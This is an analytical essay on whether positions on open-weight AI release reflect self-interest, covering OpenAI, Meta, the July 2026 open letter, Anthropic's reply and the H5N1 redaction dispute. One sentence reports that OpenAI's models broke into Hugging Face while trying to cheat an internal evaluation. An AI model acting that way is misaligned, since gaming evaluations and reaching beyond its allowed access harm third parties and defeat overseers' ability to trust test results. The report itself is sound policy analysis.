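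A richer research interface would return the probability of any word the researcher chose, from a fixed version of the model. It could also let the researcher investigate what causes the preference. Suppose Marissa fills a plastic bag instead, which makes "water" possible. The researcher records the activations for "plastic bag", then reruns the original sentence with them in place of the activations for "old sweater". If "water" becomes much more likely, the recorded activations probably carry information about what the container can hold.

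| Step | With the weights | Ordinary interface | Research interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two probabilities | Exact | Rough, after a great many requests | Exact |
| Swap the activations | Yes | No | Yes, if the host allows changes |
| Train the model on descriptions of containers and test it again | Yes, with enough computing power | Only if the company offers fine-tuning | Only if the host offers it |
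| Repeat the experiment in five years | Yes, from a saved copy | Not if the company has changed or retired the model | Only if the host keeps the same version |

Research interfaces of this kind already exist. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European project let researchers examine the activations of widely used open-weight models for free, on the projects' own computers. This is especially useful to groups that could download a large model but not run it. These projects show that the technology works, but they host models whose weights are already public, so they don't show that companies would allow the same access to closed models. Companies have instead reduced access. OpenAI's GPT-3 and a model from AI21 Labs once gave users the probabilities of words beyond the model's top choices, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model that still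 let users choose which words to measure.

### Outside scrutiny without public release

Academics also argue that society needs them to have deep access to models, because companies should not be the only judges of their own. Casper and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguished black-box access, where an auditor can only send requests and read the answers, from white-box access, where the auditor can also examine the weights and activations and retrain the model.

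White-box access makes it easier to find faults. An auditor can calculate how each small change to a request would affect the answer, and use this to search systematically for requests that defeat the safeguards. Retraining can bring out dangerous abilities that the developer's safety training only hid. If an auditor with black-box access finds nothing wrong, the model may be safe, or the auditor may have lacked the tools to find a problem. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the company had built and tested the model, which the published weights would not reveal.

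None of this requires a company to release its weights to the public. Casper and colleagues discussed technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors work without leaking the model, such as providing a research interface or having auditors work on the company's premises under contract. Their argument against limited access therefore applies more to ordinary commercial interfaces than to structured access in general.

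Supporters of open weights can answer that a few approved auditors are a poor substitute for everyone who might want to look. Tse and colleagues noted that open release extends oversight to regulators, civil society and researchers in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists ease of study among the benefits of open-weight models. Designers of a research interface have to guess which operations researchers will need, and new methods often require ones nobody anticipated. The more an interface reveals, the more it could help a rival copy the model, so a company has commercial as well as safety reasons to keep it narrow.

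### Whose permission researchers need

Developers have mostly decided for themselves which outsiders can study their models. In 2019 EFF urged OpenAI to offer all academic researchers the full GPT-2, but OpenAI chose four partners and made other academics wait. Some researchers work on companies' internal systems through joint projects or internships. However, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a National Science Foundation workshop, warns that they cannot always publish or share the results.

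| Arrangement | What researchers receive | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 partnerships, 2019 | The larger models, under contract | OpenAI | Very few partners |
| LLaMA applications, 2023 | The weights | Meta, case by case | Someone leaked the weights within about a week |
| Joint projects and internships | Use of a company's computers | The company | Researchers may be unable to publish |
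| Public research interfaces | Activations of open-weight models | The host, once a developer has released the weights | No closed models |

Sending weights to many approved researchers is insecure, while choosing a few partners makes it harder for them to be independent. A research interface could avoid the security problem because the weights would stay on the host's computers. It would protect researchers' independence only if someone other than the developer chose the projects. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests an independent board for staged releases, and a similar board could choose the projects if the developer couldn't refuse ones that might embarrass it. The developer would also have to promise to keep old versions available long enough for others to repeat the work.

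Such a scheme would be more useful to academics who study models than to those who build on them. A group that adapts a model for a hospital, for example, may need to run it on the hospital's own machines to keep patients' records on site.

### Whether dependence shows bias

An academic who needs open weights and opposes limits on their release may be protecting a career, but may also have tried to do the research through an interface and found it impossible. People who have never needed weights have less reason to exaggerate the harm of losing access to them, but they also know less about it.

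A survey could ask academics whether they would accept limits if researchers were guaranteed access. The answers would separate people who care about research from people who think everyone should have the weights. A full guarantee would satisfy both selfish and public-spirited interests in research, but the survey could distinguish these by varying who gets access.

| Guarantee that comes with the limit | Someone protecting their own work | Someone worried about research in general | Someone who thinks weights should be public |
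|---|---|---|---|
| Access for the respondent's group only | Accepts the limit | Objects | Objects |
| Access for every group except the respondent's | Objects | Mostly accepts | Objects |
| Access for all qualified researchers | Accepts | Accepts | Objects |

The 2019 and 2024 surveys included no question like this. Respondents might also give the generous answer because it sounds better. A real scheme with too few places would be more informative, because researchers who failed to get a place but still defended the scheme would be doing so against their own interests.

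An experiment could also test academics' claims about what they would lose. Independent engineers could take 100 recent papers that used open weights and try to repeat each one through a research interface. Beforehand, academics who depend on weights and equally expert colleagues who do not would predict how many attempts would succeed. Suppose the first group predicted 30 and the second predicted 60. If 60 attempts succeeded, dependence would seem to have distorted the first group's judgement. If only 30 succeeded, the first group would have been right because they knew the work better.

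An academic who uses only small, old models has little personal reason to oppose a rule that covers only the largest new ones. If such researchers objected as strongly as colleagues who need the newest models, immediate self-interest would be a poor explanation for their objections, though they might fear that the rule would later expand.

Some academics would gain from limits. A group that already has a contract with a developer of closed models can do experiments its rivals cannot, and its advantage would grow if those rivals lost their open models. Researchers could use the same survey to ask members of such groups who support limits whether they would still do so if every other group had the same access.

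## Whether positions on openness change when interests change

Most academics who need open weights have needed them for years, so it is hard to know what they would think if they didn't. OpenAI, Meta and several prominent researchers made public statements before and after their interests changed. Self-interest is the obvious explanation if a company defends openness only until it has something to sell, but AI also became far more powerful in the same years, which could have changed a sincere person's mind.

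### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* recounts that OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI released both the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1. It released GPT-2 in stages, then kept the weights of GPT-3 and its later leading models private.

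OpenAI set up a for-profit company in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. Some observers concluded that it had become secretive because its models were now worth money.

However, before OpenAI had anything to sell, its leaders already expected it to become less open. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and other colleagues that it would make sense to share less as they came closer to building advanced AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to publish its science. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. OpenAI released Sutskever's email in 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so it had reason to choose a flattering document, but the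 email's date is still evidence against the theory that revenue alone made OpenAI less open.

Sutskever wrote in the email that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI was new and had to compete with Google for researchers who wanted to publish, so openness served its interests in 2016, as secrecy did later.

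In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, and that he expected it to be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise" within a few years. He also said that competition was then a more important reason for secrecy than safety, though he thought this would change. Admitting this did not help OpenAI's reputation, so it is more believable than a claim that the company acted purely for safety would have been.

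OpenAI soon moved toward greater openness. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model. Within two weeks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, although not all his colleagues agreed. In August 2025 OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

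Beliefs about danger can explain part of this decision. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be better at biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk or go far beyond existing open models. A company that releases only models with low marginal risk could therefore publish gpt-oss and still withhold stronger models.

But such a rule does not explain the timing. Other developers had published models better than GPT-3 long before 2025, so releasing GPT-3's weights would have added almost no danger, yet OpenAI had not released them. Competition from DeepSeek explains the timing better. OpenAI also gave up little with the release, because two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it kept private.

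Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which Forlini (2026) called secretive in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. In July 2026 he joined more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies to ask the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. He remained cautious after changing employers, but his new company also benefits from secrecy, so his caution there is weak evidence of his motives. The petition is better evidence because the signatories were asking for tools that could slow their own employers.

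### Meta from Llama to Muse

In a public letter of July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg was frank about why openness suited Meta. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving away Llama would not reduce its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology. Apple had limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* presented this experience as central to his case.

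He had also said in an interview that April that Meta would not release a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible. By July 2025, he was saying that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without the weights. People could use it through Meta's own apps, and a few partners could try it through an interface. Kahn (2026) judged this even more restrictive than the paid services of Meta's rivals in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. In July Meta began selling access to the model, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. The main business reason for openness in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter therefore no longer applied.

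Meta's finances had also changed. Llama 4, an open-weight model released in April 2025, had disappointed users. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive and offered researchers very high salaries. This spending gave Meta more reason to charge for the results.

The safety explanation is harder to judge. Muse Spark scored slightly below the best closed models on a test of advanced science questions, but this does not show that it was safe to release, because nobody could download those models either. Kahn reported that Muse Spark refused 98% of requests in a test of whether it would help make a biological weapon. That result is reassuring only while Meta keeps the weights private. Meta therefore had a plausible safety reason for keeping the model closed. Yet the company said at launch that it hoped to open later versions, which would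 presumably be more capable.

Four months later, on 10 August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that can run on a laptop, and promised to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reported that Zuckerberg accompanied the release with a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

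Meta's models were improving throughout this period, so growing capability alone cannot explain why the company first became more closed and then more open. The later move toward openness could still reflect a judgment about risk. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a very capable open-weight model, so Muse Spark 1.2 would add less to what attackers could already do. But Kimi K3 also gave Meta a commercial reason to act, since Chinese companies were attracting developers with free models while OpenAI and Anthropic led with closed ones. Nolan suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum.

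Giving away Muse Spark 1.2 could cost Meta some sales, because customers could run it without paying. This counts slightly in favour of the view that Meta is acting on principle. However, *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta had already priced an earlier version below most comparable models, and that it can subsidise its AI with advertising revenue. A free model does more damage to companies that depend on selling access. Meta would provide clearer evidence of principle if it gave away the best model in the world after independent testers had found it safe to release.

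Zuckerberg also promised that Meta's independent board would be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). But he opposed a rigid government review with a fixed timetable. According to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*, flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over its closed rivals.

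### Yann LeCun and Connor Leahy

Yann LeCun defended open release for years as Meta's chief AI scientist, a position that then suited the company. In 2025 Meta began developing a closed model, but LeCun did not soften his position. That November, in his last weeks at Meta, he accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. He then left to found AMI Labs, an AI company in Paris, and continued to argue for open research.

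A principled supporter would be expected to act this way when an employer changed course, but LeCun's new interests also favour openness. AMI Labs is a newcomer that must recruit scientists from much larger companies, and many scientists want to publish, as Sutskever recognised in 2016. A harder test of LeCun's commitment to openness will be whether the company gives away the weights of models it could sell.

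LeCun's beliefs about capabilities help explain why he did not change his mind. He has long argued that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, so their progress alarms him less than it alarms Sutskever. His company depends on that belief being right, but he held it before he founded the company.

Connor Leahy changed direction more than once. He withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, but a year later co-founded EleutherAI, whose volunteers set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. In a 2021 essay he argued that releasing such a model would help AI safety researchers, who needed one to study, and would add little to the harm done by OpenAI's paper. EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022.

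That spring Leahy co-founded Conjecture, a London AI safety company that soon adopted a policy of keeping potentially dangerous research secret. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. He has since campaigned for governments to limit the most powerful AI.

Leahy's interests changed when he moved from a volunteer project to a company that benefits if people take the dangers of AI seriously. But he appealed to safety both when he favoured release and when he opposed it, and the models were different. EleutherAI was trying to match a system that OpenAI had already built and described, while the 2023 letter concerned systems that did not yet exist. Someone who judged each case by its marginal risk could support both EleutherAI's release and a pause. Of the people and companies discussed here, Leahy is the strongest example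 of someone whose position may have changed because of new capabilities rather than new incentives.

### The open letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organisations published a letter on 24 July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. A week earlier, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 and said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that the release unsettled investors and led American policymakers to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Officials were also considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories they accused of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

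Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) does not mention China. Its signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices. They also said that open weights increase competition and keep customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. These benefits are real, and the letter does not exaggerate them much.

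Its arguments about safety are weaker. The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. This is a good reason to give defenders access, but not necessarily to give everyone the weights. Three months earlier, for example, Anthropic had given software maintainers access to Claude Mythos Preview through a controlled interface.

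They also pointed out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that intruders can breach them. Both are true, but a stolen model only reaches people who could have had it under an open release, and perhaps fewer of them. The comparison with open-source software is also weak, because developers cannot patch weights after release the way they can patch code.

The signatories wanted protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". They did not say how much harm would be enough, or which abilities would make a release unacceptable. The letter therefore gives little indication of whether any finding would change its supporters' minds, though a joint letter from 25 organisations may have been too general to set such a threshold.

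### Who signed and what they sell

The number of signatories had doubled to 50 by 26 July, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) puts the number at more than 270 on 3 August. Most signatories were companies, and the August list included no university. The letter is therefore evidence of what businesses wanted rather than what machine learning researchers believed.

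Commentators found a commercial reason for nearly every major signature. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, examined the interests of the first signatories, and Forlini examined those of Nvidia, Replit and OpenAI.

| Signatory | Signed by | What it sells | Interest in open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 24 July | Computer chips | More organisations run their own models and need chips |
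| Microsoft | 24 July | Software and cloud computing; it also owns a large share of OpenAI | Customers can run open models on its cloud, so it depends less on one developer |
| Meta | 24 July | Advertising and, since July, access to Muse Spark | Free models make it harder for rivals to charge high prices |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | 24 July | They invest in start-ups | Most start-ups cannot afford to train large models |
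| Replit | 24 July | A service for building software with AI | Open models are cheaper and easier to customise |
| OpenAI | 25 July | Access to closed models | Open models compete with its products, but a ban would increase government control over releases |
| Google | 26 July | Advertising, cloud computing and access to closed models | Open models compete with some products and bring customers to its cloud |
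| Amazon | 2 August | Cloud computing; it is also a major investor in Anthropic | Open models bring customers to its cloud but compete with Anthropic |

Nvidia and Replit would probably have signed even if they didn't care about openness on principle, so their signatures are almost no evidence of motive. OpenAI and Google are more informative cases. On the day the letter appeared, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, listed them with Anthropic as the closed-model leaders that would gain most from a crackdown.

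OpenAI signed the letter a day later. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) thought that OpenAI and Google reconsidered because attention had turned to their absence. No new model could have changed OpenAI's view of the risks overnight, so public pressure is a more likely explanation, though large companies can also take a day or two to approve a signature.

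The news that week was, if anything, a reason for caution. OpenAI had just confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. Hugging Face, which benefits from open models, had signed the letter on the first day despite being the victim.

Signing also required little of OpenAI, because the letter asks the government not to restrict open models but does not commit any company to publishing one. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared officials would start deciding which models companies could offer. OpenAI had worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and export controls had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A closed-model company could therefore oppose a ban on its competitors' products to protect its own.

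### How investors reacted to open and closed models

The table assumes that companies know how open models affect their profits. Financial markets offer a rough check. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the economist Daniel Björkegren examined 47 major model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. He added up the daily changes in US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it, adjusting for the general trend and for overlapping releases.

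The rate on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The difference between the two was statistically clear, but the rise around open releases was less certain. The models' performance did not explain the pattern, nor did whether an open model's developer was Chinese.

Investors may have expected open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow money for their own AI projects. Björkegren could not tell these explanations apart. His results also depend on the assumption that the release dates were unrelated to other economic news. They measure what bond traders expected, so they don't show why anyone supports openness.

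His figures on share prices are more relevant to the letter but less reliable. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Many of these differences were too small to rule out chance, and some disappeared when he added 2025 releases. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value.

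Investors evidently did not think R1 was good for chip sales, though they may have been reacting more to reports that DeepSeek had trained its models cheaply than to the open weights. Still, the common claim that Nvidia supports open models because they sell chips is less certain than it sounds. Nvidia was nevertheless willing to risk money on the idea that open models sell chips. 吕 reported that in March 2026 the company planned to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, partly to make its hardware the industry standard.

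### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. It had never released an open-weight model, and its products compete with free ones. Two studies cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found that open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* that the company had been valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

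In a statement published on Anthropic's website on 27 July, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal.

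Amodei proposed three other measures. Each has a rationale that does not depend on Anthropic's profits, and each could also help the company.

| Proposal | Amodei's reason | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Authoritarian governments could otherwise build more powerful AI than the United States | Chinese competitors would have less computing power |
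| Stop distillation on an industrial scale | It lets Chinese developers partly evade the limits on chips | Competitors could not cheaply learn from its models |
| Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed | Tests can detect risks before release | Open models may find the tests harder to pass, because users can remove their safeguards |

He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but disputed their claims about safety. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. This argument is more specific than anything about safety in the letter. It also depends on a prediction about what future models will be able to do, and he wanted tests to settle the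 question.

The proposal on distillation attracted the most criticism. Masnick argued that a model trained on another's outputs is learning from them, not stealing, and that Anthropic had trained its own models on whatever text it could find. The company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The test of unwelcome cases is fair here, because Anthropic wanted more protection for its own outputs than it had given some authors. But the charge of hypocrisy is not a reply to Amodei's point that distillation helps Chinese developers catch up with fewer chips.

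Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, applied the same test to the signatories. *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (钟, 2026) reports that he asked when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software that ties many developers to its chips, and what Microsoft's support for openness implied for Windows and Office. Other developers answered with lists of projects that the two companies had already opened. His question exposed a tendency among companies, including Anthropic, to favour openness in the parts of the industry where they do not make their money.

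Some of Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain by self-interest alone. Amodei mostly agreed with a letter that Google and OpenAI signed, and he could have avoided several days of criticism by signing it too. He also cited research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. If this research succeeded, it would weaken one of the best arguments against Anthropic's open competitors.

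His position does not seem to have changed when Kimi K3 became a commercial threat. He referred readers to an essay he had published six months earlier, which described the same two dangers. But Anthropic sold closed models throughout that time, so his consistency cannot show whether he would hold the same views if he ran a chip company. New capabilities may have strengthened his concern, particularly after Claude Mythos Preview, but they are not needed to explain a view he already held.

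Anthropic could test its own sincerity by publishing the weights of its oldest models. Amodei says that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities benefit everyone, and Anthropic's oldest models are much weaker than many that people can already download. Publishing their weights might reveal some trade secrets and take a few customers from the company's cheaper products, but it would show that Anthropic applies this view to models it owns.

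## Virologists and the redaction of the H5N1 papers

Virologists argued about similar limits in 2011 and 2012, with far less money at stake than in the dispute over open-weight models, where almost every company had a commercial interest. Two research groups had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and a US advisory board asked them to publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Many virologists objected, often for the same reasons machine learning researchers later gave.

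### The advice to remove details

The H5N1 virus kills birds in large numbers but rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. By late 2011, more than half of the people known to have caught it had died. Epstein (2025) explained in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that scientists feared the virus might evolve to spread among people while remaining as lethal. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison both received US government funding to study whether this could happen. They used ferrets, the usual substitute for people in flu research, and both found that the virus could adapt to mammals.

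Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called it "very bad news" and described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both papers. It had ruled on only one earlier case, in 2005, when government scientists recreated the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) notes that the board quickly supported publication in that case. It opposed full publication of the H5N1 papers, unanimously according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

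The government made the advice public on 20 December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) says the researchers should publish their general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The advice was not binding. In the same statement, NIH promised a secure way for people with a legitimate need, such as public health officials, to see the missing details.

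The board's main concern was deliberate misuse. Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that it also feared full papers would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accident more likely. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld the results of publicly funded research, after submission to a journal, because of possible misuse.

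### The pause and the board's reversal

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause any research that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They still defended the work as safe and important, while acknowledging the intense public debate. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) warned on 30 December that the research could undermine a new international agreement on preparing for flu pandemics, in a statement listed in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In February, the WHO brought experts together to discuss the two studies. The researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at the meeting, then revised their papers.

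The board met again on 29 and 30 March, in closed session and with a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections. MDedge reported that the decision brought the board into agreement with the WHO. The two journals published the papers later that year.

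The members who changed their minds cited new data and changes to the papers. They also cited a diplomatic concern that other countries might think the United States was hiding information that could protect their people. Outsiders could not see the unpublished data or attend the briefing, so they could not judge how much each reason mattered.

### The arguments about the missing details

The board's 18 voting members had the same evidence in March and still disagreed about Fouchier's paper.

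| Question | Majority of 12 | Minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon use the paper to cause harm? | Probably not, because the altered virus did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because it seemed to spread through the air and to be as harmful as the natural virus |
| Would the details help officials watch for dangerous strains? | They might help officials judge the risk from viruses found in animals | The virus might evolve differently in nature, and looking for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones |
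| Would they help with vaccines and other preparations? | They might guide vaccine stockpiles and the choice of strains | The benefits were unlikely to arrive in full in the near term |

The minority noted that existing surveillance systems could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. This is a strong point, because a list of warning signs is of limited use to officials who will see them too late. The majority could reply that surveillance might improve, and that officials would also use the details to assess strains that had not yet begun to spread.

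Virologists also wanted publication for the sake of research. The virologist Vincent Racaniello thought other scientists needed the paper to find out what controls the spread of H5N1 (Zimmer, 2011). He thought the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view, and a list of approved readers would probably leave them out. Supporters of open weights make the same objection to letting companies give access to a few outside researchers of their choice. The objection is somewhat weaker for H5N1, since an unknown scientist could analyse the published data but would need a secure laboratory to continue the experiments.

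Some of the information was already circulating. Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish* reproduces a statement in which the journal pointed out that Fouchier had discussed the work at the September conference and then with journalists. But knowing that something is possible is less useful to an attacker than knowing how to do it, and the board had always wanted the general conclusions published. If earlier disclosure justified full publication, researchers could also escape any limit by talking about their results before anyone reviewed them.

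The most practical objection to redaction was that nobody had found a way to share the details with only the people who needed them. The government had promised a system for this in December. In March the board was still asking for it. All 18 members agreed that it was badly needed, and the board wrote that the legal questions were complex. Without such a system, redaction would also have kept the details from health officials in countries where the virus was common. This was a good reason not to redact the papers permanently, but it could also have justified a longer delay while the government built the system.

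Scientists also disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* gives 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, of which 340 (59%) were fatal. Peter Palese objected that this figure counted only people ill enough to go to hospital. If hospitals had missed nine of every ten infections, for example, the true rate would have been about 6%, which would still be terrible in a virus that spread as easily as ordinary flu. Michael Osterholm and Nicholas Kelley replied that blood surveys of exposed people supported a rate of 30% to 80%.

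### Who had something to lose

Fouchier and Kawaoka had careers and future grants at stake. They had reached similar results at about the same time, so each risked losing credit if the other published first. Redaction threatened that credit less than rejection would have, because both would still have announced their discoveries in leading journals. But other scientists could not easily have repeated the work or built on it, and the precedent might have affected every later paper from their laboratories.

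Fouchier's public description of his virus in September was more alarming than the board majority's assessment in March, which drew on clarifications from both researchers. Researchers can draw attention to a discovery by describing it dramatically, then make it easier to publish by describing it more carefully. Anthropic was in a similar position when it stressed the power of its Mythos model in April 2026 and played down a bypass of its safeguards in June. In both cases the later account may have been more precise. The board's majority accepted the later account of the virus after examining the data, although six members who had seen the same data did not.

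The year-long pause is better evidence that the researchers acted on principle, because they gave up work they thought was safe. However, when 39 leading scientists stop together, each loses less than one who stops alone, since their main rivals cannot get ahead of them. They may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules from governments. They paused only the experiments, while the two papers remained under consideration.

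Some scientists in the field supported limits. The board's chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, told Nature that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous," in an article that Scientific American republished as *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The board included experts in microbiology and infectious disease as well as in national security, so its unanimous vote in 2011 was partly a decision by scientists. But board members may have been more worried about misuse than their colleagues, and they were not voting on their own papers.

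The division continued after publication. In 2014 the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks and benefits objectively. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was safe and essential, and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess because results are often unexpected. The argument about unexpected results is reasonable, but if the risks are that hard to assess, nobody can be confident that the research is worth them.

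### From reviewing papers to reviewing experiments

The board thought it had become involved too late. It wrote that researchers and funders should identify dangerous work early, not when a paper is ready to publish. American policy has mostly followed this advice by controlling which experiments the government funds. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the day before the board's reversal, the government announced new rules requiring federal agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1.

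In 2014 federal laboratories reported several accidents, including the contamination of a mild flu virus with H5N1. None involved an engineered pandemic virus, but that October the government paused funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The Department of Health and Human Services ended its part of the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such projects. In its guidance for that review, the government expected results to be "responsibly communicated", whereas in its 2013 H5N1 rules it had expected researchers to share them broadly.

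The new review examined only four projects in seven years, by Epstein's count. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and refused the last. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Epstein concluded that either these respondents had misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the relevant work.

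A 2024 policy was meant to replace these rules, but a May 2025 executive order suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for another policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July and bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen more transmissible. A single independent body must review borderline projects. Researchers who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

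NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from 28 July, said that projects already suspended would stay suspended until NIH had its own rules. The government expected those rules by mid-November. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Infectious disease researchers had an obvious interest in opposing the new policy, but some of its critics had supported stricter rules. Huxiu (虎嗅网) quoted Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted more government control of risky pathogen research, as saying that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, thought its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,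 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the government should invest in safe laboratories and training instead of prohibiting research.

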